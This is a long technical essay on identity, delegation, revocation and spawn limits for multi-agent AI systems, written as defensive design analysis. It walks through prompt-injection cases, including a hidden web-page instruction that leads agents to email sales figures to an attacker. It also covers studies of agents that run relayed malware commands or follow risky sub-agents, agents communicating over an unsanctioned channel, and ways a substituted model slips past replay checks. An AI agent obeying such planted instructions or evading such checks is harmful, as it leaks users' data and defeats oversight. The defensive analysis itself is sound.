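Suppose the research agent's credential is valid from 10:00 to 10:30, and the user revokes it at 10:05 because someone has stolen it. A verifier that doesn't check for revocations will accept it for another 25 minutes. In general, if a credential lasts T minutes, the user revokes it after t, and news of the revocation takes up to p minutes to reach the verifier, the thief can use it for at most

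min(T − t, p)

minutes more. A verifier that never checks has no p, so only the expiry time protects the user.

| What the verifier does | Longest use after 10:05 |
|---|---|
| Never checks for revocations | 25 minutes |
| Never checks, and allows five minutes for clocks that disagree | 30 minutes |
| Reads the revocation log every 300 seconds | about 5 minutes |
| Reads the revocation log every 60 seconds | about 1 minute |

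Nelson recommends the two polling intervals for batch and real-time systems, and a clock allowance of at most five minutes. In Prakash's protocol, a revocation list is optional. HDP has no revocation and its approvals last 24 hours by default, so an approval withdrawn after five minutes would remain valid for another 23 hours and 55 minutes, though only within the same session. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more.

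A spending ledger limits the damage in the meantime. At ten searches a minute and 10 cents each, 25 minutes of misuse would cost $25. If the search service deducts the cost of each search from the research agent's balance, the thief can't spend more than the 50 cents.

Shorter credential lifetimes reduce the need for revocation, but agents then have to renew more often, and work stops if the issuer is unreachable. A verifier that checks the log before every action also needs a connection. The June version of Nelson's protocol lets verifiers work offline by skipping the revocation check, and Nelson warns that they may then accept a revoked receipt. The user can mark a receipt as requiring the check, in which case an offline verifier must refuse it. Requiring the check seems right for a payment but unnecessary for a web search.

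Revocation can't undo what an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation blocks future reads of the sales files but doesn't remove figures the agent has copied, and nobody can recall an email that has reached its recipient. If the agent has submitted a purchase, only the seller's system can cancel it. Nelson's protocol lets harmless actions such as reads finish and requires the agent to abort others immediately. If the agent aborts while waiting for the seller's reply, the money has to stay reserved until the seller confirms whether the purchase went through, as in Zhu and Wang's budget scheme.

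### Withdrawing one delegation

Agents don't always form a tree, because two agents can delegate to the same one. Suppose the research agent and a fact-checking agent both delegate to a translation agent, which uses its own dictionary agent. If the research agent no longer needs translations, it should be able to withdraw its delegation without interrupting the fact-checker's work.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for this case, which Zhou and Zhang's survey includes among methods for tracking withdrawn authority. They represent delegations as a graph in which each arrow, or edge, runs from a delegator to the agent that received the work. Let reach(G) be the agents that can be reached from the user by following the arrows in graph G. If someone revokes edge e, the agents that should lose authority are

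T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where the backslash means "without". An agent loses authority only if every path from the user to it used the withdrawn edge. In the example T is empty, since the fact-checker still authorises the translation agent.

Simpler methods can revoke too many agents or too few. Revoking the translation agent and everything below it would cut off two agents that the fact-checker still needs. If the dictionary agent belongs to another company, a method that covers only one company's records can miss it even when its authority should end.

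Revocations also have to be calculated together. If the research agent and the fact-checker both withdraw, the translation agent loses all authority, although neither withdrawal alone would disconnect it. Software that calculates each withdrawal separately from the original graph and then combines the two lists of revoked agents will therefore revoke nobody.

Liu and colleagues replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input from LangGraph, a framework for building agents, 20 times each. Their method kept all 320 shared agents that a tree-based method would have wrongly cut off. The method's rule guarantees this result, so it mainly shows that the software works. The finding that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with more than one parent is more informative, because it shows that the problem is realistic, although the set is too small to show how common it is.

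The rule has to run separately for each permission. If the research agent alone gave the translation agent access to the sales files, that access must end even though the translation work continues. The rule suits a withdrawn request better than a compromised agent. If an attacker controls the translation agent, the user should revoke all of that agent's permissions, whoever granted them. The result is exact only for revocations that the verifier has received, because Liu and colleagues leave their delivery to other systems.

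### Stopping every descendant

To end the whole job, the user has to stop the orchestrator and all its descendants. Nelson's protocol has an option for this, in which software works down level by level from the revoked receipt and marks every descendant receipt as revoked. Without this option, the children's receipts remain valid.

In the May version, a verifier that receives a sub-receipt checks the parent's signature but not whether the user has revoked the parent. A revoked orchestrator could therefore issue a sub-receipt just after the software had finished marking its descendants, and the new sub-receipt would pass. Checking every ancestor for revocation would close this gap and, with a maximum depth of three, add only a few lookups per action.

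Revoking all of a sub-agent's credentials doesn't stop it from running. It can still call the model, spend money and create children that need no special permission. The harness should first refuse all new spawns in the tree, then revoke the credentials and finally terminate the running agents. If it terminates agents first, those still running can create replacements.

### Meaning and liability

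A signature can prove that two agents had identical terms, but not that they understood them the same way. For example, the orchestrator may use "last year's sales" to mean sales in the calendar year, while the research agent uses each firm's financial year. The hashes would match and the quotations would be genuine, but the figures wouldn't be comparable.

Structured permissions only partly avoid this. In Nelson's example, a user authorises an agent to write to a calendar without meaning to let it delete every event. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests before they start, but note that models tend to comply rather than object. A precise description of the required result is probably the better protection, since the contract in the table could define the year.

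Legal liability is also unsettled. Tomašev and colleagues propose that it follow the chain of contracts. If the search agent's mistake causes a loss, the orchestrator holds the research agent liable, and the research agent seeks compensation from the search agent. For long chains, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person for new authority.

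This is a proposal for how agents should contract, not an account of the law. An AI agent ordinarily has no legal personality or money, so a claim would have to be against a person or company. If one company runs all three agents, their contracts can help it find out where the mistake happened, but there is no second company to sue. If different companies run them, a signed contract is useful evidence of what each agent received and promised. Whether it binds the companies depends on the law and on the agreements between them.

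A signed approval can also shift blame onto someone who had little control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into delegation chains merely to absorb liability. Under Nelson's protocol, an agent that needs an action outside its receipt can ask the user to sign a small additional receipt. Nelson acknowledges that a malicious company could send so many of these requests that the user stops reading them. Any the user signed without reading would still be valid authorisations. Nelson recommends a minimum interval between requests.

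## Counting agents that can create their own identities

Suppose the operator of the market report allows each agent five children, and the harness counts them by the name on each spawn request. The research agent has used all five. If it can create a key pair and register it under a new name, the harness finds no children under that name and allows five more. A hundred new names allow 500 more children. Every request can have a valid signature, because the research agent holds each private key.

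Certificates alone don't limit the number of agents. If the company's issuer certifies any program that requests a certificate, a thousand search agents can all prove their identities, and every harness will accept their messages. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as a threat that many agents with valid identities can together exhaust a system's storage and bandwidth. A spawn limit therefore works only if agents can't create their own identities and the issuer limits how many it grants.

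### The Sybil problem

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many separate parties. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for peer-to-peer networks, which protect data by keeping copies on several independent computers. If one attacker poses as all of those computers, the copies give no protection. An identity in such a network can be the hash of a public key, which nobody else can forge, but anyone can create more identities by generating more keys.

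Douceur argues that without a trusted authority, nobody can reliably count strangers on a large network. One alternative is to require computation for each identity. The checker sends a random number y, and the newcomer must find x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in n zeros in binary. Each additional zero doubles the work of finding an answer, but checking an answer takes only a single hash.

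An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest party can still pass as ten parties. The checker also has to test everyone at the same moment, or an attacker can solve one puzzle after another and collect unlimited identities. Agents start at different times, so a puzzle can only slow an attacker down. If each puzzle takes a minute on one processor core, that core can obtain 1,440 identities a day.

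Douceur also considers a rule that admits a newcomer if q accepted identities vouch for it, but q dishonest parties can then admit any number of false identities. If an agent tree admits a child on its parent's signature alone, then q = 1, and a single hijacked agent can admit any number of false identities.

Software can create new identities with very little effort. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Some of those people may have had good reasons to run many agents, but anyone who counted each agent as an independent party would have greatly overestimated how many there were.

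When agents vote, a hijacked agent that can create identities can supply the majority. For example, it could get a false sales figure accepted if the orchestrator relies on agreement among most of its checking agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, gives newcomers very little weight. But if a newcomer has a hundredth of the weight of an established agent, 1,000 newcomers still outweigh nine established ones. The paper therefore also calls for limits on how fast anyone can create identities, and for a registration charge on operators.

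A count of identities can also be lower than the number of agents running. Otsuka and colleagues point out that hundreds of copies of an agent can run at once under one identity, all presenting the same credential.

The problem is easier inside a single company because the company can act as the trusted authority. It loses that advantage if it lets agents issue credentials to their own sub-agents.

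### Why offline tokens can't limit siblings

An agent with a Biscuit token or macaroon can give a child a more restricted version of it without contacting a server, so no server records how many children the agent has.

In Prakash's protocol, suppose the orchestrator holds a token with a $5 ceiling. It creates a 50-cent token for the research agent, then 99 more for other agents. A service that receives one of these tokens can follow the path from the user to that agent and check that no ceiling is higher than the one before it:

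$0.50 ≤ $5.00

All 100 tokens pass. The conservation rule for budgets would require the children's shares to fit within $5 together, but

100 × $0.50 = $50.00

The service receives only one of the 100 tokens, so it can't check the sum of their spending limits. As a result, the tokens together permit $50 of spending under a root token limited to $5.

The depth field doesn't help, since all 100 children are on the same level. At the protocol's default depth of three, with 100 children per agent, there can be 100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 valid tokens. Prakash found that adding a delegation takes about half a millisecond, so one program could create the first hundred in about a twentieth of a second. None of the 600 attacks in Prakash's tests involved siblings.

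Narrowing can't replace the record of spending that Prakash leaves to other software because, as Zhu and Wang point out, narrowing doesn't use anything up.

Numbering the children wouldn't fix this. Suppose the orchestrator may have ten children, and each child's token must contain a number from 1 to 10. The orchestrator could give number 3 to two children that use different services, and both services would accept it. To catch the duplicate, the services would have to check a shared record of the numbers in use, so the system would no longer work offline. If each token worked at only one service, that service could keep the count itself, but the tokens would be much less useful.

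### Remedies and what they cost

The most complete remedy is an issuer that grants each child its identity, budget and authority in one step. The issuer looks up the parent in its own records and counts the child toward the whole tree's total, so a new name doesn't start a new count. An OAuth server that handles every delegation could do this, although the token exchange standard doesn't require it to count anything. However, the issuer has to be reachable for every spawn, and anyone who takes it over controls the whole tree.

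Counting by lineage also requires that agents can't choose their own parents. Otherwise, a hijacked search agent could use the orchestrator's allowance by naming the orchestrator as its parent. OpenClaw's harness records each child's parent session itself, as "host-owned facts, not tool arguments". It uses these records to decide which memories a child may read, and a child with an incomplete record inherits none. If the parent session resets, existing children lose access even if the new session has the same name. The same kind of record could be used to count all the agents in a tree. But the harness only records agents that it starts, so other services have to refuse agents that have no record.

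Another remedy is to make each credential usable only once. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tested this at eBay on signed payment mandates. Their verifier keeps a shared registry of used nonces and also checks that the mandate is for this task, agent and seller. In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the replayed or redirected mandates, while theirs stopped all of them. This difference follows from the design, because the simpler verifier had no check for either attack. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, which is a more informative result.

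Every service that accepts single-use credentials has to check the same registry. *APEX* (2026), another payment design, marks a token as consumed in a ledger, so a second use fails even if the token hasn't expired, but this protection covers only a single server.

Making tokens single-use stops an agent from using the same token twice, but it doesn't stop the agent from creating many tokens. If the orchestrator can create tokens offline, it can put a different nonce in each of 100 tokens, and every one will work once.

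A ledger can prevent the resulting overspending by reserving capacity before each action. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the company ChainIT. The ledger sets aside the money for a payment, and the system then issues a credential that lasts seconds or minutes and works once, for that exact payment. In the paper's example, two $4,000 requests arrive together when an agent has $5,000 left of its monthly allowance, and the ledger reserves money for only one.

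If a payment needs a person's approval, the ledger reserves the money before the request goes to that person, so no other payment can use it in the meantime. A slow approver can therefore block other payments that the budget would have covered. The paper reports no measurements.

Reservations also have to survive crashes. Zhu and Wang ran ten test scenarios on their own budget system and killed its processes nine times, just before and just after it saved a change. An independent checker found no overspending, though it did catch a deliberately faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. Typical operations took 10 to 12 milliseconds on a single machine, much less than a model call, but a real network would add delay.

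### A spawn service for the market report

These remedies can be combined in one spawn service. The version below is a sketch that uses parts of the designs above, not an existing product. Suppose the operator allows two levels of sub-agents, 20 sub-agents in total and a shared token bucket with ten spawn permits. The orchestrator has already created the research agent, which now wants a search agent:

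1. The research agent's model calls the spawn tool with the task "Find last year's sales" and asks for web search and 10 cents. Its harness adds a request number and sends the request to the spawn service over mutual TLS.
2. The service reads the requester's identity from its certificate and finds research-agent-1 in its own records, at level one of job report-31. It ignores anything the request states about the agent's parent or level.
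3. The service checks that level two is allowed, that the job has a permit and a place left, and that the research agent has 10 cents available and may delegate web search. In the same atomic step, it uses up the permit, reserves the money and writes a log entry. The entry contains the names of parent and child, the child's level and budget, and a hash of the task. If any check fails, the service reserves nothing and returns an error.
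4. The platform starts a harness for search-agent-2. This harness generates a key pair and sends the public key to the service. The service confirms with the platform which program is calling and signs a certificate that lasts two minutes.
5. The service issues a delegation token for web search, up to 10 cents, with no right to delegate further. The token names the child's key and its account in the ledger.
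6. The search agent starts work. The search provider reserves the price of each search from that account before running it. After the agent finishes, the service returns any unspent money to the research agent, once no charges are outstanding.

Step 3 changes the records as follows:

| Record for report-31 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents created | 1 | 2 |
| Spawn permits left | 9 | 8 |
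| Research agent's available balance | 50 cents | 40 cents |
| Reserved for the search agent | 0 | 10 cents |

The request number prevents retries from creating extra agents. If the service's reply gets lost, the harness sends the same request again and receives the same child.

Suppose hidden instructions on a web page make the research agent try to create 100 search agents at 10 cents each. The spawn service approves five, which uses up the 50 cents, and refuses the rest. The research agent could generate its own keys and write its own tokens, but the search provider would reject those tokens because the spawn service hadn't issued them. The gateway to the model has to apply the same rule, or the unregistered agents could still run.

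The research agent might also run a hundred copies of itself under its own certificate, as Otsuka and colleagues describe. The service would still count one agent, but the spending limit would hold because all the copies would pay from the same 50 cents. A count of agents should therefore always be backed by a ledger that every paid service uses.

Neither limit constrains an agent that has found its own computer and its own access to a model. Reid and colleagues discuss this extreme case, in which an agent copies itself and evades shutdown. They recommend containing it with caps on population and total spending, but those caps work only on systems the company controls.

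### When the spawn service fails

If the service is unavailable, the harness should refuse new spawns and let the parent do the work itself. If it instead allowed unlimited spawns until the service recovered, an attacker could remove the limits by flooding the service with requests.

A company can reduce its dependence on the service by dividing the allowance in advance. For example, it could run a local copy on each of four machines and give each copy five of the 20 places. Each machine could then create up to five agents while cut off from the service, and the total could never exceed 20. But a machine that needed eight agents would have to stop at five, even if the other three machines were idle. Zhu and Wang's proof about agents that lose contact applies to places as well as money, so no design can avoid this loss entirely.

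Rate limits also delay legitimate bursts. If the token bucket starts with ten permits and gains one a minute, starting the Fermat team's 999 helpers would take about 16 and a half hours, more than half the length of the 28.7-hour run. An operator who expects such a job can approve a higher limit for it beforehand. Separate queues for each job prevent one burst from delaying other jobs, and the service should keep some capacity free for commands that stop agents. It should also check permits before it signs certificates, so that refusing a flood of requests takes little computation.

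A compromised spawn service can do more damage than one that is down, because it can create any number of agents with valid certificates, budgets and log entries. Blackburn and colleagues list compromise of their issuer as a remaining risk, and Lan and colleagues leave compromise of their verifier out of scope. Separating the ledger from the certificate signer can help, if the signer issues certificates only for reservations the ledger has signed. An attacker then has to take over both to create false agents, but both also have to be working for every spawn. A spending cap at the model provider also helps, because the spawn service can't raise it.

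### Agents from different organisations

A spawn service can count only the agents of organisations that trust it. According to Reid and colleagues, the open internet may have no party with the standing to issue identities to everyone. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer.

Companies that do business with each other can avoid the problem by counting only what crosses the boundary between them. If another firm supplies the search agent, the user's company can open an account for that firm, put 10 cents in it and ignore how many agents the firm uses. SAGA's limits on contacts and requests also work at that boundary. These methods limit what the other firm can spend or request, but not how many agents it creates.

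Agents from unknown operators are harder to count because they can create new identities. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a person vouch for each program that visits a website, and that the site receive only a limited number of tokens in each period. The tokens don't identify the person. The paper acknowledges that this vouching would be worthless if one person could vouch for any number of programs, so something still has to limit how many identities each person can hold. An authority could do this by checking government-issued numbers, for example, but everyone would then depend on that authority.

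Such checks count people, not agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats establishing that agents are distinct without relying on a single registrar as an open problem. Agents have no bodies to check, and copying one costs almost nothing. Requiring a deposit for each agent could be a substitute, but it has the same weakness as Douceur's puzzles, because an attacker with more resources can create more identities. A limit per person avoids that weakness but is hard to set. A limit of ten would have capped Moltbook's 17,000 known people at 170,000 agents, but it would also have prevented any of them from running a team as large as the Fermat project's.

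## What a valid signature does not prove

A signature shows which key signed a message and that nobody has changed the text since. It doesn't show that the signer was acting on good instructions. Suppose the orchestrator of the market report can open the internal sales files and send email. The search agent opens a web page with hidden instructions and follows them. It writes in its report that the findings need to be compared with the company's own sales figures, and that an analyst at a certain email address will do this. The search agent's harness signs the report with the right key. The research agent's harness checks the sender, recipient, time, task and nonce, and all of them pass. The research agent repeats the request in its own signed report, and the orchestrator emails the figures to the address, which belongs to the attacker.

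Nobody forged, altered or replayed a message. Delegation tokens didn't prevent the theft either, because the orchestrator used authority that the user had given it for legitimate work.

### The confused deputy

The orchestrator in this example is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

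In the classic remedy, the deputy uses the requester's authority instead of its own. Agents can do this when a request is explicit. If the search agent asks the orchestrator to email a file and attaches its delegation token, the orchestrator's harness can request the file under that token. The token covers only web search, so the file server rejects the request.

This remedy works less well when the deputy is a language model. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, so its programmers could have tracked which files the user had chosen. When an orchestrator reads a sub-agent's report, a sentence in it can affect the orchestrator's next tool call. That call looks like the orchestrator's own decision, and an ordinary harness has no record that the sub-agent's text prompted it. Zhou and Zhang argue that access control for agents has to separate influence from permission. A retrieved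 document may supply facts for a decision, but it shouldn't gain the power to approve anything just because the model has read it.

### How readily agents obey other agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents based on 18 models install malware. They delivered the instructions in three ways: directly from a user, hidden in a document that the agent read while answering an innocent question, and through one agent that read the document and passed the command to a second agent that could run it.

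| Source of the instructions | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 |
| A document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

The three models that had resisted the document all ran the malware when another agent asked, including one that had also resisted the user. The innocent users still got correct answers to their questions, so they had no sign that anything was wrong.

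The researchers tried six versions of the instructions up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if it obeyed even once, so these figures don't measure how often a model obeys. A model that obeyed in 5% of independent attempts would have a 60% chance of obeying at least once in 18 attempts. The difference between the document and the other agent is more informative. The most effective version worked on 14 models when it came from a document and on all 18 models when it came through another agent.

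Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust fellow agents and apply weaker safety rules to their requests, but their experiment changed more than the sender. The second agent's only job was to carry out instructions, and it received the bare command without the manipulative wording that surrounded it in the document and might have aroused suspicion. Either difference could explain why it complied. A cleaner test would give the same agent the same words and change only the stated sender.

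In a follow-up test on three of the models, the second agent's tools strongly affected whether the attack worked. When the agent had only a tool for testing network connections, it picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest of the command, so the attack failed. When it had a file-search tool that can also start other programs, the attack worked on all three models. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist planted instructions better.

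### When proof of identity increases trust in the wrong agent

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each orchestrator had four sub-agents. One ignored a danger, followed an attacker's instructions or sought more authority, while the other three worked for the user. The orchestrator couldn't change files itself, so it had to decide which sub-agents to consult and which to let act. The tasks came from 30 risky situations, such as a tool for freeing disk space that deletes too much. The tests covered 16 combinations of eight models and three harnesses and produced 27,826 valid runs.

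When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the harness OpenCode and 100% for Kimi K2.6. These percentages seem to describe a fairly small group of runs, because the paper counts only 760, less than 3% of the total, in which a sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction. A more common problem was that orchestrators received no contradicting evidence, which happened in 73.2% of tasks when they could choose how many sub-agents to consult.

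The orchestrator also saw labels, some of them false, that could show a sub-agent's model, its quality tier or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. Orchestrators obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Mao and colleagues attribute such shifts to the labels alone, but in the examples they describe, the models behind the labels changed too, which may explain part of the difference.

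Certificates can prevent false labels, so Mao and colleagues tested proof of identity as a defence, along with hiding the labels and requiring a check before any action. The table gives harm scores at the end of a run, where higher is worse. An AI judge assigned the scores, and Minimax-M3 was the only orchestrator in this test.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
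| Labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Labels proved genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Proving the labels genuine raised harm in all three harnesses. Mao and colleagues explain that the proof made the labels more credible, but a sub-agent with a genuine identity can still have a harmful goal. The evidence for this effect is limited because it comes from one model and harm rose by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three harnesses but raised final harm in two of the harnesses, and no defence reduced final harm in all three.

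A harness can check identities and still hide them from the model by verifying the certificate in software and passing on only the content of the report. This keeps an impressive name from influencing how the model evaluates the evidence.

### Injections that spread, and channels that nobody signs

A hijacked agent can pass the attacker's instructions on to others by including them in its ordinary output. The next agent reads and follows them, then passes them on in its own output. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which one manipulated image, relayed from agent to agent, hijacked more than a million of them. If every hijacked agent misled one new agent in each round, the number of hijacked agents would double each time and pass a million after 20 rounds.

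Encryption and signatures stop an outsider who intercepts and changes messages. In an injection that spreads from agent to agent, the attacker doesn't need access to the channels between them, because the hijacked agents relay the instructions themselves. Each harness signs the harmful text correctly, and the next one accepts it.

Agents may also communicate outside the channels that an operator has secured. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board inside a shared service for installing software packages. Authenticating the official channel doesn't show that it is the only one, so an operator also has to restrict and monitor everything else that agents share, such as storage and caches.

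### One unverifiable agent in a chain

A compromised agent with a valid certificate could secretly run a different model and sign whatever it produces. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes to detect this by replay. A verifier runs the declared model again on the recorded input, with the same settings, and compares the two outputs. This doesn't work for agents whose output varies too much from run to run. Zhou argues that one such agent undermines verification for all the agents after it:

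1. A user's request passes through a chain of agents, and each agent's output becomes the next one's input.
2. Nobody can replay agent k, so nobody can show that its declared model produced its output.
3. A replay of the next agent can show that it processed its input correctly, but that input may have come from the wrong model.
4. The same problem carries over to every later agent, so nobody can trace their outputs back to the user through verified steps.

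Zhou assumes that an attacker can control the network and take over some agents, but can't forge signatures or compromise the people at the start of the chain. Each sender signs what it sends, so a compromised agent can't lie about the input it received. Zhou also assumes there is no other way to verify agent k.

The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it nearly restates the definition of a fully verified chain. It matters only if the user needs to know which model did the work. If the research agent returns five sales figures with source pages and quotations, ordinary software can check the quotations whichever model found them. Zhou's remedy relies partly on such checks, because it lets a human review, trusted hardware or a second execution serve as a checkpoint that restores verification for later agents. A human reviewer doesn't learn which model produced the sales figures,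 so the review helps only because checking the result can replace checking the computation.

A chain can also pass every replay and still do harm. If the search agent read a web page with hidden instructions, the page is part of its recorded input, so the replay reads the same page and is likely to produce the same harmful report. The verifier then finds no discrepancy. For such attacks, Zhou relies mainly on a signed log that helps investigators find afterwards where the instructions entered.

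Replay also has practical limits. Zhou scores how closely two outputs match, with 1 meaning identical. Repeated runs scored 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, and Zhou sets the pass mark for prose at 0.10 to allow for such variation. The average match between different providers was 0.114, which is above the pass mark, although Zhou describes it as well below. A substituted model could often pass on this measure alone, so Zhou adds three other measures of similarity and flags an output that fails any of the four.

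Even a reliable comparison leaves room for rare misbehaviour. If a substituted model would fail the comparison on a fraction p of requests, it passes n independent checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 99% confidence, n passes in a row show only that

p ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

This limit is about 9% after 50 checks and 2.3% after 200. An attacker who wants the sales figures needs to succeed only once.

### Giving a misled agent less to misuse

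Narrow authority limits the damage a misled agent can do, whatever it signs. In Prakash's tests, a verifier stopped a search agent from sending email. It would have done so whether the agent was malicious or had followed hidden instructions.

The market report remains vulnerable because the orchestrator has broad authority and reads text from the web. The operator could remove the orchestrator's email tool and have the harness deliver the finished report to the user at a fixed address. This would prevent the theft by email with little downside, but many other jobs require an agent to read outside text and write to outsiders.

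Agents can also gain tools while they run, for example from a plugin marketplace, without any change to their certificates. Zhou's design puts a hash of the agent's complete set of tools in its certificate. If the current tools no longer match the hash, the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set.

Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't stop it from reporting false information when it has been misled. The search agent needs no extra permission to name the wrong firm as market leader, because its job is to report what it finds.

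### Checking the action as well as the sender

Zhou and Zhang separate three checks that a single email may need, and a signature helps only with the first. Authentication establishes that the orchestrator is the caller. An action policy determines whether the orchestrator may send email, and an information-flow policy determines whether these sales figures may go to this address.

Their survey describes ToolFence, a system that checks where the sensitive values in a tool call came from. In the market report, it could block an email to an address that came from a web page instead of the user. This restores some of the information Hardy's compiler lacked about who had chosen the file. ToolFence depends on accurate records of where each value came from, which are hard to keep when a model paraphrases or combines its sources. A strict rule would also block legitimate work, since people often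 want an agent to find an address online and write to it.

Claude Code has an optional "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, judges the agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the output of its tools. Text on a web page that misleads the agent therefore doesn't reach the classifier directly. But if the agent emails an address it found on a suspicious page, the classifier can't tell where the address came from and has to judge the email from the user's request and the other tool calls.

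When an agent delegates a task, the classifier checks whether the task matches what the user wanted and can refuse the delegation (InfoQ, 2026). When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report, but can then only add a warning. The parent model then decides what to do with a report that may contain instructions to ignore warnings.

Checks have to come before the action. Mao and colleagues examined runs in which the orchestrator consulted all four sub-agents and received contradicting evidence. Risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so later. Once a dangerous action had finished, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. But checking first raised the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

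### Scanned reports and human approval

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code's scan of sub-agents' reports catches forged formatting but doesn't check whether the content is malicious. A polite request for the orchestrator to send the sales figures to an analyst would pass unmarked. Any tool call the orchestrator makes in response still has to pass the session's permission checks, and Anthropic warns that the scan doesn't replace restrictions on what a sub-agent can access.

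Claude Code also has a rule that only the permission system or the user's own messages can approve a pending permission request. If the research agent reports that "the user has already agreed to this email", that report does not count as approval, even with a valid signature.

The rule doesn't cover actions that need no approval. A sub-agent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal instructions, so a misled orchestrator can direct it to do anything its permissions already allow. A user who carelessly approves one sub-agent's request can also widen what the orchestrator may do. When a background sub-agent asks for permission, Claude Code shows the user which one is asking, but if the user chooses an answer that lasts for the rest of the session, it applies to the orchestrator as well.

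In auto mode, the classifier makes many of the decisions a person would otherwise make. InfoQ quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, who points out that most companies' governance documents still name a human as the approver. A rule that no agent may speak for the user offers less protection if another model decides instead of the user.

Claude Code has a related rule for separate sessions that exchange messages. Anthropic instructs Claude never to ask another session to do something its own session has blocked, and to return such work to the user instead. The rule is meant to keep one session from turning another into a confused deputy, but it is an instruction to the model, and a hijacked agent may not follow it. The remaining protection is that each session keeps its own permissions, so the request fails if the receiving session also lacks the necessary permission.

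### Attribution and the exclusion of outsiders

Signatures still make attacks harder. If messages are unsigned, anyone who can write to the message queue can pose as the orchestrator, but once they are signed, an outsider has to steal a key, compromise a harness or get a genuine agent to read harmful text. The operator can then focus on protecting keys and controlling what agents read, instead of treating every message as a possible forgery.

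Signatures also help an operator investigate. If the sales figures leak, the operator can follow the signed reports from the orchestrator back to the research agent and then to the search agent. The operator can revoke the search agent's credentials and look for other agents that received its messages.

The log has to include what each agent read as well as what it sent. With only the sent messages, the operator can trace the harmful request to the search agent that first signed it, but not to the web page that caused it. If the operator then replaces the search agent and leaves the page accessible, the new agent may open the same page and sign the same request with a new key.

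## Standards, adoption and who should vouch for agents

An operator can choose the keys, tokens and logs for its own agents, but agents from two companies can authenticate each other only if both companies follow the same standard. As of late 2026, the two main protocols describe how agents can prove their identity but don't require them to, and neither limits how many agents an agent may create.

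### What MCP and A2A require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data through programs called MCP servers. In the version dated 28 July 2026, authorization is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that servers use OAuth if agents reach them over the web, and that servers on the user's own machine take their credentials from that machine's settings.

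If a server adopts the OAuth rules, the agent's software must name that server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. If a dishonest search provider tried to use the search agent's token at the company's file server, the file server would refuse it. But MCP doesn't require a token to record which agents passed the request along.

A2A connects agents to each other. Version 1.0 (about March 2026) lets an agent ask callers for an API key, a web login, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth) or mutual TLS. Declaring these methods and signing agent cards are both optional under the specification. However, the specification requires a check of the caller's permissions on every operation, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). An agent that doesn't authenticate its callers has little to base that check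 on.

The specification recommends that clients verify a card's signature when there is one. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that this gives assurance only where agents choose to sign. An attacker can replace a signed card with an unsigned one unless the client requires a signature. A signature can also include the web address of the key used to check it, and an impostor could supply that address too. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) therefore treats trust in the signer as a separate decision.

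A2A also has a procedure for an agent that needs more authority partway through a task. Suppose the search agent reaches a paid database. It marks its task as waiting for authorization, which doesn't itself authorize anything. The research agent does the same, and the request travels up to the user. The credential should then go to the search agent over a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read it if it were passed down that way.

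### Drafts and official guidance

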